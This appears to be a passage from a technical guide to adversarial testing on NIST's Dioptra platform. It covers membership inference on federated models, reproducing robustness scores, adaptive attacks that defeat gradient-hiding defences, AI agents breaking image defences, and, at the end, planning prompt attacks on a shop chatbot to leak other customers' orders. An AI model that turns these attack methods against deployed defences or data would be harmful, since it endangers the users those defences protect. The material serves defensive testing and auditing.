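Mitchell reported in June 2025 that most teams re-identified 20–30% of the records, even when the models had noise. In the soybean test, a team had to say which of the four clients had used each record, or that none had. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, Bertoli (2026) puts the score for random guessing at about 26%, so most teams had learned little or nothing about which client had used a record.

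Bertoli, who took part in the event, did much better. He trained seven membership attacks from ART, the library in Dioptra's standard workers, and combined their outputs with the model's loss in an eighth model. He fitted that model on the client whose membership list he had. Of 73 test records, he placed 39 correctly without noise and 28 at ε = 200. At ε = 10 he placed 18, about as many as he would have got by guessing.

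For the client with the known list, Bertoli also measured the true-positive rate. There were 13 members and 103 non-members, and he allowed at most one false alarm:

| Noise | Members the combined attack found | Members a simplified LiRA found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| ε = 200 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

A tester who had tried only the simplified LiRA would have concluded that ε = 200 was safe. The sample is small, so each member accounts for almost 8 percentage points, but finding four members with no more than one false alarm is still evidence of a leak.

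Bertoli's attack weakened as the noise increased, whereas NIST NCCoE reported similar resistance at every setting. The drop from 39 records to 18 is too large to be luck. One possible explanation is that NIST's 80% describes a single client's model and Bertoli's score covers all the clients, so an attack on one heavily memorised data set might have kept working while the rest failed. Bertoli's noise-free and noisy models also used different optimisers and normalisation layers, so some of the fall between no noise and ε = 200 may have causes other than noise.

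In both accounts, the noise ruined the models before it offered dependable protection. When Bertoli simulated the full federated training and tested on new soybeans, accuracy was about 93% without noise and 80–85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10 it was between 16% and 47%, on a task where guessing gets 25%. The organisers found that some models failed completely at their task and still leaked membership. They recommend reducing the number of columns before adding noise, which makes the model's task easier and lets it tolerate a lower ε. According to NIST's *PETs Testbeds* page, updated in October 2026, the code and the soybean data are public, so anyone can now try this.

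### Genomic models in Dioptra

Dioptra's genomic work concerns a different problem, errors in DNA analysis. Laboratories read DNA in fragments, and software then identifies variants, the places where a person's genome differs from a reference. The software makes more mistakes in some regions, such as long repeats. StratoMod, the NIST model that the Dioptra team has been training and testing on the platform, predicts these mistakes, including which real variants a given method is likely to miss.

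The webinar slides give no results for StratoMod in Dioptra, but Dwarshuis, Tonner and colleagues published results from their own tests in *StratoMod* (2024). They trained the model on 80% of the data from one person's genome and tested it on the rest and on the genomes of two other people. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.96 for changes to a single letter of DNA and 0.985 for insertions and deletions. Here, that area is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a variant that the software found than to one it missed. A Dioptra user who repeats the work can check her results against these numbers.

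These tests involve no attacker, so they provide no evidence of how well Dioptra handles poisoning or privacy attacks. The slides list membership inference among the attacks a user might run on Dioptra, and the public soybean data would be suitable for trying it. The tester could train the model in one entrypoint, run ART's membership attacks in another and save the list of members as an artifact. If the data came from real patients, that list would be as sensitive as anything the attack could reveal, and every user of the installation could open it.

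## Repeating a test and checking someone else's result

Suppose a city is deciding whether to license the delivery robot that reads street signs. The developer reports that its sign classifier has a robust accuracy of 45.0% under a sticker attack, and the city hires an auditor to check the figure. The developer ran the test in Dioptra, so the auditor can start from the records of that test, but she first has to decide what kind of check the city needs.

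The easiest check is to ask the developer's team to run the same code again, which catches careless mistakes and chance results. The auditor could also run the developer's code and data herself. If she gets about the same score, it probably doesn't depend on something peculiar to the developer's machines. Or she could write her own sticker attack, photograph her own signs and see whether the classifier misreads about as many as in the developer's test. This takes the most work, but it is the only one of the three checks that could reveal a flaw in the developer's test.

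The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, calls these checks repeatability, reproducibility and replicability, in that order. Until 2020 it used the last two terms the other way round, so in older papers it is safer to look at what the researchers did than to rely on the term.

NIST's stated goals for Dioptra include making it "reproducible" and "traceable". NIST uses "reproducible" to mean that Dioptra automatically creates snapshots of resources "so experiments can be reproduced and validated". This helps the developer's team repeat a test and an auditor reproduce it. "Traceable" means that Dioptra tracks the full history of experiments and their inputs, so the auditor can find out which job produced the 45.0% and with what settings. Neither goal covers replication. If an auditor imports the developer's attack plugin, any mistakes in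 it carry over to the auditor's test.

### What a finished job points to

A snapshot is a stored version of a resource at one moment. NIST gives experiments, plugins, entrypoints and artifacts as examples of resources that have snapshots. Snapshots don't cover the folder of datasets or the software inside the workers.

With the Python client, the auditor can look up a finished job's parameters, input artifacts, status, snapshots and logs. According to NIST's *Source code for dioptra.client.jobs*, she can also get each metric's latest value and history, and the ID of the matching MLflow run.

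Suppose the developer ran the job in March, then in April changed the plugin that saves and loads its models. The March model will still load, because Dioptra ties each artifact to a snapshot of the plugin that holds its loading code, as NIST's *Artifacts* explains. The exception is an artifact that someone registered by hand without naming a plugin snapshot. Users can download it, but a later job can't use it as an input.

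Rerunning the March job takes more care. According to NIST's *Experiments Client Methods*, a new job uses the latest version of the entrypoint unless the user gives the number of an older snapshot. A request for the March version might look like this, with invented numbers:

```python
client.experiments.jobs.create(
    experiment_id=7,
    entrypoint_id=12,
    entrypoint_snapshot_id=48,
    queue_id=3,
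    values={"sticker_size": 50},
    artifact_values={"model": {"id": 20, "snapshotId": 61}},
)
```

If the auditor leaves out the fourth line, the job will run the April workflow, perhaps without an error. She also has to supply the saved model's own snapshot number. If a colleague attaches the same entrypoint to the experiment again, Dioptra updates the experiment to the newest version.

In NIST's *Create Entrypoints* guide, the user attaches plugins, which contain the attack code, to an entrypoint by ID number. The guide doesn't explain whether an old entrypoint snapshot keeps the plugin code as it was when the snapshot was made. To check this on any installation, the user can write a task that prints "March", run it, change it to print "April" and then rerun the old entrypoint snapshot. If the log shows "April", the snapshot alone isn't enough to repeat an old test. Either way, the developer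 should keep the plugins in Git, a version control system, and record which commit each job used.

Users can also change these records. The Python client lets them post a metric to a job by hand with a timestamp they choose, attach an artifact to an existing job, set a job's status to "finished", or delete a job. A developer could therefore run twenty tests, keep the one with the best score and delete the rest. Dioptra's records are very useful to a team reviewing its own past tests, but they give an auditor only weak evidence if the team is dishonest.

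### Taking over a job

If the developer lets the auditor log in to its installation, she can send the request above and have a new score as soon as the job finishes. But that job runs on the developer's machines, with whatever is in the developer's data folder. To reproduce the result independently, she needs her own installation:

1. She copies the original job's parameters, logs, metrics and snapshot numbers, and saves them outside Dioptra.
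2. She asks the developer for the plugin code, the task graphs, the datasets, the trained model, the attacked pictures and the exact versions of the containers.
3. She installs the same release of Dioptra with the same workers.
4. She imports the plugins, entrypoints and types. NIST's *Import Resources* describes three sources: a public repository on GitHub or GitLab, an archive file and a folder. Each must include a short settings file that lists what to import.
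5. She puts the datasets and the trained model in a folder that the workers can read. The import step doesn't cover them, and its limit of 50 MiB per file would exclude many models anyway.
6. She runs a small job that reads the model from that folder and saves it as an artifact, so that later jobs can use it as an input.
7. She creates an experiment, attaches the entrypoint and starts a job with the original parameter values. Her installation assigns its own ID numbers, so she can't reuse the developer's.

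In the fourth step, she should ask for a particular commit, because a branch name such as `main` will get her whatever code is newest that day. Dioptra converts the branch name to a commit and returns the commit's ID, which she can compare with the one the developer wrote down. For an archive, it returns a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. She also has to choose what happens if a resource with the same name already exists. The "fail" option is safest because it stops the import. "Overwrite" deletes the existing resource and "update" changes it, and either could spoil someone else's test on a shared installation.

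She can then repeat the test in stages. First, she scores the developer's saved model on the developer's saved attacked pictures. This step should involve no randomness, so she should get 45.0%, give or take a picture or two. If she doesn't, the model file, the labels or the scoring code must be different. Next, she runs the attack again on the saved model, which may give a slightly different score if the attack starts from a random point. Finally, she retrains the model and attacks the new one. If a large gap appears only at this stage, the cause is probably in the training, and she doesn't have to search the whole workflow for it.

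### What can still differ

Even with the same code and parameters, the auditor may get a different score. Dioptra's records cover some of the possible causes:

| What may differ | What Dioptra stores | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The seed, if it is a job parameter or part of the task graph | Set a seed for every package that uses random numbers |
| Order of GPU calculations | Nothing | Turn on deterministic settings and note the GPU model |
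| Containers and packages | The choice of queue, but no list of packages | Keep the containers' fingerprints and a full list of package versions |
| Datasets in the shared folder | The path, if it is a parameter | Record a fingerprint of the files |
| A model on someone else's server | Whatever the task saves | Save every reply, with the date and the model's version |

**Seeds.** The user has to supply the task that sets the random seed, as in NIST's example task graph. Python, NumPy and PyTorch each have their own random number generator, so a task that seeds only one leaves the others unseeded. If nobody set a seed, the auditor can't repeat the run exactly, but she can run the test several times and see whether the developer's score falls within the range she usually gets.

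A GPU adds up many numbers at once, and the order can change from run to run. The order affects the result because computers round after each addition. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks often use, adding 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 16,777,216, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two 1s first gives 16,777,218. Small differences like this can grow over thousands of training steps. PyTorch has a setting that allows only deterministic operations and raises an error if an operation has no deterministic version, but code usually runs more slowly with it on. Even then, according to PyTorch's documentation, results may differ between versions or between CPUs and GPUs.

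NIST labels Dioptra's containers with either a release number, such as 1.0.0, or a branch name, such as `dev`. The `dev` containers are the latest development builds, so the same label can refer to different software next month. When a user verifies a container's signature, the output includes the container's digest, which is worth saving because it identifies the container's exact contents.

Custom workers need more attention. The example in NIST's *Create a Custom Worker Container* lists the packages to install without their versions. Anyone who rebuilds the worker from that list a year later will probably get newer versions, and a new version of an attack library may have different default settings. The user can specify an exact version of each package, but those packages install others whose versions may still change, so it is better to save the finished container as well. Dioptra doesn't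 prompt the user to do this. The conditions for custom workers in NIST's *Worker Container Requirements Reference* cover passwords, addresses and network connections, and none requires a worker to report its packages.

**Datasets.** According to NIST's *Add a Dataset*, jobs can use a file as soon as someone puts it in the datasets folder on the host machine. If a colleague corrects fifty labels in that folder, a rerun of an earlier job will use the corrected labels, even though the job's parameters are the same. The examples in NIST's *Mount Data Volumes* make the folder read-only for the workers, so a job can't alter or delete the data by accident, but people with access to the host machine can still change it. A simple precaution is to give each version of a dataset its own folder and start each job with a task that logs a checksum of the files.

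If a task sends its images to a model on a vendor's server, the vendor may replace that model between runs. An auditor can still check how the saved replies were scored, but may be unable to get new replies from the same model.

deriva-ml, a research tool for machine learning on catalogued scientific data, records more of this automatically. For each run, it stores the data version, the Git commit, the exact Python package versions and a description of the machine's software. A Dioptra user who wants the same has to write a task that collects these details and saves them as an artifact. Writing the task might take an afternoon, and the user could reuse it in every entrypoint.

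### How much training runs vary

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues measured how much results vary between identical training runs. They trained six widely used networks on three datasets, repeating each run with the same data, code and settings. Even after they excluded weak models, identical runs differed in accuracy by as much as 10.8 percentage points.

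They also removed the deliberate randomness from training, such as random starting parameters, so that only the software libraries and hardware could cause differences. Overall accuracy still varied by up to 2.9 points, and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4 points. The city's auditor should therefore compare the scores for stop signs separately, because two models with nearly the same overall accuracy may differ greatly on one kind of sign. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 83.8% didn't know or weren't sure that libraries and hardware could cause variation.

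Those figures are the largest differences they found, and most runs are much closer together. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), Picard trained a classifier on CIFAR10 with 10,000 seeds. The standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 0.2 points, but accuracy was nearly 2 points higher with the best seed than with the worst. A developer who tries many seeds and reports the best result can therefore report accuracy a point or so higher without improving the method.

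Both studies measured accuracy on ordinary pictures. Robust accuracy may vary by a different amount, so the auditor has to measure the variation for the classifier she is checking.

### Can the auditor reject the developer's figure?

Suppose she retrains the sign classifier three times with different seeds, attacks each new model, and gets robust accuracies of 41.8%, 43.1% and 42.4%, all below the developer's 45.0%. She wants to know whether 45.0% could be an ordinary result of the same procedure.

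The average of her scores is 42.43%, and their standard deviation s is 0.65 points. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which one further run should fall 95% of the time:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

Here n is the number of runs, and t comes from a standard statistical table. It is large when n is small, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. For three runs t is 4.30, so the margin is

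4.30 × 0.65 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 3.2 points,

and the interval runs from 39.2% to 45.7%. The developer's 45.0% falls inside it, so she can't reject the figure.

She would have reached the opposite conclusion if she had used the confidence interval for the average, which many programs report by default. That interval, 40.8% to 44.0%, shows where the average of many runs would probably lie, but the developer reported a single run, which can easily fall outside that range.

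More runs would narrow the prediction interval. If they had the same average and spread as the first three, she would get:

| Runs | Margin | Interval | Is 45.0% inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 points | 39.2% to 45.7% | Yes |
| 4 | 2.3 points | 40.1% to 44.7% | No |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 40.5% to 44.4% | No |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 40.9% to 44.0% | No |

The fourth run narrows the interval more than the next six combined, so an auditor who can afford only three should try hard to pay for one or two more. Real runs won't exactly match the average and spread of the first three, though, and 45.0% is so close to the interval's limit at four runs that she would be wise to do ten. She should decide on the number beforehand, because if she keeps adding runs until the developer's figure falls outside the interval, she will reject correct figures too often.

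The formula assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to confirm that. It also assumes that she varied everything that varied for the developer. If she had attacked the same saved model three times, her scores would probably have been closer together, and the interval would have been too narrow to judge a newly trained model.

If she tests with the developer's pictures, chance in the choice of pictures affects both teams' scores equally. If she uses 1,000 new pictures instead, she would have to include an extra margin of error of about 3 points in the calculation.

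Suppose ten runs do exclude 45.0%. The developer may have cheated, but it may also have used an older version of a package, used a dataset with different labels, or reported the best of several runs. With a spread of 0.65 points, the best of ten runs averages about 1 point above the mean, or 43.4% here, so that probably wouldn't explain the whole gap. She should ask the developer for all its scores and go back to the staged comparison.

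### What a published result should include

A reader who wants to check a robustness score needs to know:

- what the attacker wants, what he can see and how much he can change, with the scale of the budget
- the name of the attack and all its settings, including the number and size of the steps
- the formula for the score, and the counts as well as the percentage
- the same model's clean accuracy
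- how many times the team trained and attacked the model, every score, the seeds, and how it chose the score it reported
- the Git commit of the plugins, the task graphs and the job's parameters
- the release of Dioptra, the digests of the containers, the version of every package and the model of GPU
- where the data came from, how the team split it, and a fingerprint of the files
- the trained model and the attacked pictures
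- for a model on a remote server, its version, the dates of the test and the saved replies
- the results of the jobs with no attack and with an extremely strong one.

Few developers will publish all of this. A company may want to keep its model private, and secret test pictures become much less useful once anyone can train on them. The company can still publish fingerprints of the files. If it later gives the files to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor can use the fingerprints to confirm that they are the ones behind the published score.

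If a developer will provide only a few of these items, the seeds and the individual scores are good ones to start with. They take up one line, and readers can use them to judge how much of a difference between two models could be luck.

### A faulty test can repeat perfectly

Suppose the developer set the strength of a noise attack on the wrong brightness scale, so the attack barely changes the pictures and the classifier gets 97% of them right. The auditor imports the code, checks every fingerprint, uses the same seed and also gets 97%. She can repeat the test ten times with other seeds and get a very narrow prediction interval, but the result still won't show how well the classifier withstands the intended attack.

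Fixed random seeds can reproduce a mistake. Anyone who reruns the NIST tutorial that used seed 0 for both the data and the noise should get the same faulty result, and could take the match as a sign that the code is right.

To find such faults, the auditor has to read the code or replicate the test with her own. But two teams that write separate scripts and call the same function in ART will share any bug in that function. To avoid this, she could use a different library or write a simple attack such as FGSM herself, which takes about ten lines of code. The most independent test of the robot would be to print a few dozen stickers, put them on real signs with the city's permission, and drive the robot past them without using Dioptra at all.

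## What a robustness score does and does not show

Suppose the auditor finds no fault in the developer's test and confirms that the sign classifier reads 45% of the test signs correctly under the sticker attack. The other 55% prove a weakness, because she has a picture of each one that the classifier misreads. For the 45%, she knows only that this attack, with these settings, didn't produce a sticker that works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

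A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of pictures for which no change within the budget produces a wrong answer. A test tries only a few of the permitted changes. The best possible attacker could also break every picture that the test breaks, so on those pictures

true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

The 45% is therefore an upper bound, and a tester cannot try every permitted change. Even if an attacker could only make each pixel of a 784-pixel digit lighter or darker by a fixed amount, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures, a number with 237 digits. For some defences, researchers can prove mathematically that no change within a small budget will alter the answer, which gives a lower bound. Without such a proof, the tester can only look for better attacks.

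### Combining attacks

The simplest improvement is to run several attacks and count a picture as robust only if the classifier gets it right under all of them. Suppose a classifier reads 100 pictures correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 40 of them, attack B breaks 35, and 15 pictures are in both groups:

| Result | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Only A breaks it | 25 |
| Only B breaks it | 20 |
| Both break it | 15 |
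| Neither breaks it | 40 |

The two attacks together break 60 pictures, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. A tester who reported only the stronger attack would give 60%, and one who averaged the two scores would give 62.5%. Both figures overstate robustness against an attacker who can use whichever attack works on each picture.

She needs the result for each picture, because the totals don't show how much the groups overlap. With only the totals, the combined figure could be anywhere from 25% to 60%. In Dioptra, each attack job should save its predictions as an artifact so that a final task can load them all and count the pictures that withstood every attack. The attacks must also share a budget, or the combined score will reflect an attacker with more freedom than the threat model allows.

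In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested defences for an AI shopping agent that picks a product from a web page. They made eight altered versions of each page and scored each defence on the worst one. Testers can also use AutoAttack, a ready-made set of complementary attacks with no settings to tune. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), AutoAttack significantly lowered the scores of many models that researchers had thought reliable. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, describes a harsher benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks, each at 20 strengths. It reports that worst-case robustness was below random guessing, even where the average across attacks had improved.

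Repeating one attack also counts as combining attacks, since PGD may succeed from one random starting point and fail from another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that a real attacker can try many versions in private before using one, so measured success rates are lower bounds. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%.

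### How a defence can hide its gradients

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses a model's gradient to find inputs that fool it. A defence can block PGD by making the gradient useless, without removing the weakness that the attack would have found.

The three-pixel model from the evasion section illustrates this. Its weights are 2, −1 and 3, its pixels are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and it classifies the image as a "1" because the weighted sum is 0.6. Suppose the developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before it reaches the model. If an attack raises the first pixel to 0.31, the step rounds it back to 0.3 and the weighted sum stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, so PGD has no direction to move in, and the model appears to resist the attack perfectly.

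An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when he calculates the gradient. The weights tell him to lower the first and third pixels and raise the second. With a budget of 0.16, the pixels become 0.14, 0.76 and 0.04, which the defence rounds to 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The score is now

2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = −0.6,

and the model reads a "7". Without the rounding, the score would have been −0.36, so in this case the defence made the attack slightly more effective.

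This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Athalye and colleagues developed the general version. The attack sends each picture through the real defence to get the model's answer, but calculates the gradient as if a smoother function stood in the defence's place. If a cleaning step g returns a picture that closely resembles its input, the substitute can be a function that does nothing:

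gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x),

where f is the classifier. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them.

Some defences hide the gradient by altering each picture at random, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. The attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. Other defences pass the picture through a long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or become enormous. The attacker can often rewrite the problem to avoid calculating a gradient through the chain.

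Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary, undefended classifiers that read marks on ballots. The models were often so confident that rounding made the probability of their answer exactly 1, which left the loss with no slope to follow. A modified loss function solved the problem. The bank's digit classifier could easily have the same fault, which would give it an excellent robustness score.

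A black-box attack doesn't use the model's gradient, so it may succeed where a white-box attack fails. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021) tested nine defences with black-box attacks. In the adaptive version, the attacker trained a substitute model on labels from the defended model. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. Developers with full access to their model should therefore run black-box attacks too.

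### When researchers attacked published defences again

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their developers' tests. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that many attacks use, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training, which did not hide its gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10, about what its developers had reported.

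After that, nearly everyone who proposed a defence began to test it with adaptive attacks. To check whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences. They got past all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a model without the defence. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for some other defence. Tramèr and colleagues blamed how the tests were done, because the tools for a proper test already existed. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective.

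A more recent example involves image compression as a defence. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, put several compression methods in front of a classifier of everyday photographs and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255:

| Compression method | No attack | Attack that ignores the defence | PGD through the defence | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
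| Hyperprior, a neural network | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, set to produce realistic detail | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 34.5% |

PGD did not lower the Hyperprior defence's accuracy, even though it used the defence's own gradients. Räber and colleagues' strongest attack instead used gradients from a network they had trained to imitate the compression, and it cut accuracy to 1%. When the defence was JPEG compression, an attacker who didn't know about it made little difference to accuracy, but one who knew about it left only about one picture in twenty correctly classified.

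Räber and colleagues argue that CRDR is different because it replaces lost detail with realistic new detail, which makes successful attacks much harder to find. But the attacks in the table took only ten steps. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, CRDR's accuracy under PGD was 36.1% after 10 steps, 23.3% after 50, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. The decline slows, so more steps alone probably wouldn't bring accuracy to zero, and some of the robustness may be real. Still, 19% is a much better estimate than 35%. Adding CRDR to eleven models that were already robust lowered the accuracy of every one.

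Lin and colleagues found the same pattern with their shopping agent in 2026. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defense and 8.3% when the attacker did. With a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. With a version that adds more noise, it fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%. They used only 60 pages, so most of these figures have margins of error of around 10 points.

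The purifiers may look better partly because they are harder to attack properly. JPEG barely changes a picture, so an attack can treat it as if it did nothing. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), diffusion purifiers alter even clean pictures too much for that. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts how robustness estimates for such defences have fallen. One re-evaluation found about 46.8%, and another found 16.8% after controlling the random choices. That control may give the attacker more help than would be available in practice, but Lin and colleagues treat even their own adaptive scores as upper bounds on robustness.

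### Defence tests in HEART and Armory

Someone following a tutorial can easily make the mistakes these researchers found. HEART's *DoD Tutorial* uses JPEG compression to defend a model that finds vehicles and people in drone pictures. Under attack, the model's mean average precision (a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1) is 0.085 without compression and 0.274 with it. But the tutorial's code calculates the attack on the undefended model, so the 0.274 applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. The attack also takes a single step of 0.01, a third of its stated budget.

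The tutorial acknowledges that it would be better to attack the whole system, but says gradients can't pass through the compression. A substitute gradient would get around this. The tutorial instead uses an "adaptive" patch, reasoning that compression is less likely to remove a strong pattern in one small area. This choice takes the defence into account, but the program again calculates the patch on the undefended detector. The tutorial tries the patch on one picture, where several detections disappear, and gives no score. These results show that JPEG compression helps against one weak attack, but the 0.274 does not measure the defended model's robustness.

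Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives results for patches on 100 test items, with and without a defence that it doesn't name. The Masked PGD attack succeeded 99% of the time in both cases, and even the small patches succeeded 97% of the time. Another attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded 56% of the time without the defence and 61% with it, a difference well within sampling error for 100 items. The defence didn't help against either attack. A tester who had run only Robust DPatch would have thought the undefended model far less vulnerable than it was.

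### Warning signs for a reviewer

The first five rows below are the signs of hidden gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed. The other rows come from later work on how tests go wrong, including *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which warns against using too few steps, the wrong step size and too narrow a range of attacks.

| Warning sign | Where to look in Dioptra |
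|---|---|
| FGSM does more damage than PGD | Metrics of the two jobs |
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one | Metrics, if the team ran both |
| Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change pixels without limit | Metric of a job with the largest possible budget |
| Random changes break pictures that PGD couldn't | Predictions saved by both jobs |
| A larger budget does no more damage | Metrics of the jobs at each budget |
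| The steps are too few or too small to reach the budget | Job parameters or task graph |
| Accuracy is still falling as the number of steps grows | Metrics of jobs with more steps |
| The attack used the undefended model | Task graph and input artifacts |
| Random noise in place of the gradient does as much damage | Metric of a job written for this purpose |

The Hyperprior defence shows several of these signs. The attack that ignored the defence did more damage than PGD. With 400 steps, accuracy was still 77.8% at four times the budget. When Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient with random noise, the score at the original budget was 79.2%, compared with 78.9% with the real gradient. If the developer had run those jobs in Dioptra, a reviewer could have spotted the problem from the metrics without reading code.

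Dioptra's records can't show much about a test that nobody ran, but a reviewer can learn something from which tests are missing. If the records contain only projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks at one perturbation budget, the reviewer should ask for at least a black-box attack and a test at a very large budget. The reviewer also has to read the attack code, because an entrypoint called `adaptive_attack` may run an attack that isn't adaptive.

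A defence can also pass the checklist and still hide its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the five signs as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. The signs are good reasons to distrust a score, but their absence doesn't prove the score is right.

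### From a score to a decision

The city still has to decide whether to license the delivery robot. Since 45% is an upper bound, it should first ask what it would decide if the true figure were zero and any sticker could fool the camera. If it would still license the robot, perhaps because the robot also carries a map of every stop sign and slows to a crawl at each crossing, it doesn't need a better attack test. If it would accept 45% but refuse 0%, the score isn't enough to justify a licence.

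The city also needs to estimate how often attacks will happen. Suppose the robots pass stop signs 200,000 times a year, and the sign has a hostile sticker on 200 of those passes. With a robust accuracy of 45% for stop signs, the camera misreads 110 of the 200. If it also misreads 1% of ordinary stop signs, that adds about 2,000 errors. A defence that raised robust accuracy to 60% would prevent 30 errors a year, but if it also lowered clean accuracy by one point, it would cause about 2,000 more.

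Attackers don't choose signs at random, though. One person could put a sticker on a sign that the robots pass 30 times a day, and keep replacing it until one worked. That sticker could cause almost 11,000 errors in a year. The average over all test signs is a poor guide to the harm this attacker could do, because he needs only one vulnerable sign. The city could reduce the harm more cheaply by having staff inspect any sign for which the camera's reading doesn't match the map.

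The harm from an error depends on what the robot does next. A robot that misreads a parking sign may wait in the wrong place, while one that misses a stop sign may roll into traffic. So the city should find out whether the brakes rely on the camera alone.

The test pictures also have to resemble the city's streets. If the developer photographed the signs only on dry summer days, the city has no evidence of how the model performs on wet November evenings. A few hundred pictures taken by the robot's camera on its real routes in bad weather would show whether clean accuracy drops.

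A decision can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues argue that attacks on images, which critics had long dismissed as impractical, now matter because people trust AI models to check facts and compare products. New attacks also appear after release, and NIST's June 2026 proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt supports continued testing. As a condition of the licence, the city could require a new test each year and after any change to the model or the routes.

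### Do standard tests help buyers or mislead them?

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and repeat. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for public, standardised testing tools because the ability to check AI systems is falling behind their capabilities. Taylor set up the NIST centre that tests commercial AI and now heads an AI company. The argument is about powerful AI systems in general, but it also applies to image classifiers, because buyers can't compare results if every vendor chooses its own attack and budget.

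Standard tests are most reliable when a model fails them. If PGD reduces a classifier's accuracy to 5%, the buyer can reject it without running a stronger attack. Standard tests also suit regression testing, which checks whether an update has made a model worse. If the sign classifier scored 45% in March and 30% in April on the same pictures, the attack now succeeds on some pictures where it failed in March, and the developer can look at those pictures. A rise from 45% to 60% is harder to interpret, because the update may have made the gradients less useful to the attack without making the model more robust.

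Comparisons between vendors can be badly misleading for the same reason. A buyer who ranked the compression defences by accuracy under ordinary PGD would put Hyperprior first, with 78.8%, and CRDR a distant second. Under the strongest attacks, CRDR's accuracy was 34.5% and Hyperprior's was 1.0%. Ranking models by a standard attack is safer when they use the same kind of defence, such as several adversarially trained classifiers.

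Vendors can also design their defenses to suit the test, deliberately or not. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 20 as a defense on photographs containing text. Accuracy was 66.9% against attacks built to survive qualities from 60 to 95. When they added an attack built to survive qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 57.1%. A vendor that knew the range in the standard test could choose a setting just outside it and score better without being any safer from an attacker who adapts to that setting.

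A buyer deciding whether to approve a product has even more reason not to rely on standard tests. All thirteen defences in the 2020 study had passed expert review, and a purchasing department is unlikely to catch what the reviewers missed. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because each defence needed its own, but this has become less true. In the final 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 37% of real-world image defences and 87% of simplified ones written as exercises. Those agents used models such as Claude Opus 4, and the models available now are much stronger. It is becoming sensible to have an agent attack the defence in addition to running the standard test, although if the agent failed, the result would still be only an upper bound on robustness.

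A buyer can therefore use standard attacks to rule out products and pay for an adaptive attack on the one she wants to approve. Someone who doesn't work for the vendor should carry it out and report the attacks that failed and the time spent on them. If the vendor advertises "60% robust accuracy", she can ask for the contract to use something like "at most 60% on these 1,000 pictures, within this budget, after five attacks, two of them designed against this defence" instead.

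## Testing large language models and frontier systems

Dioptra can also test large language models, because it runs any Python code. A plugin can load an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters, or send prompts to a model on a vendor's server. Other tasks then score the text that the model returns.

Suppose a shop has a customer-service chatbot that looks up orders. Garak or Inspect would usually be the better tool, but the shop tests its other models in Dioptra and wants all the records in one place. It wants to know how often an outsider can get the chatbot to reveal somebody else's order. Its tester could use five tasks:

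| Task | What it takes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Load prompts | Files of attack prompts and ordinary customer questions | A table of prompts |
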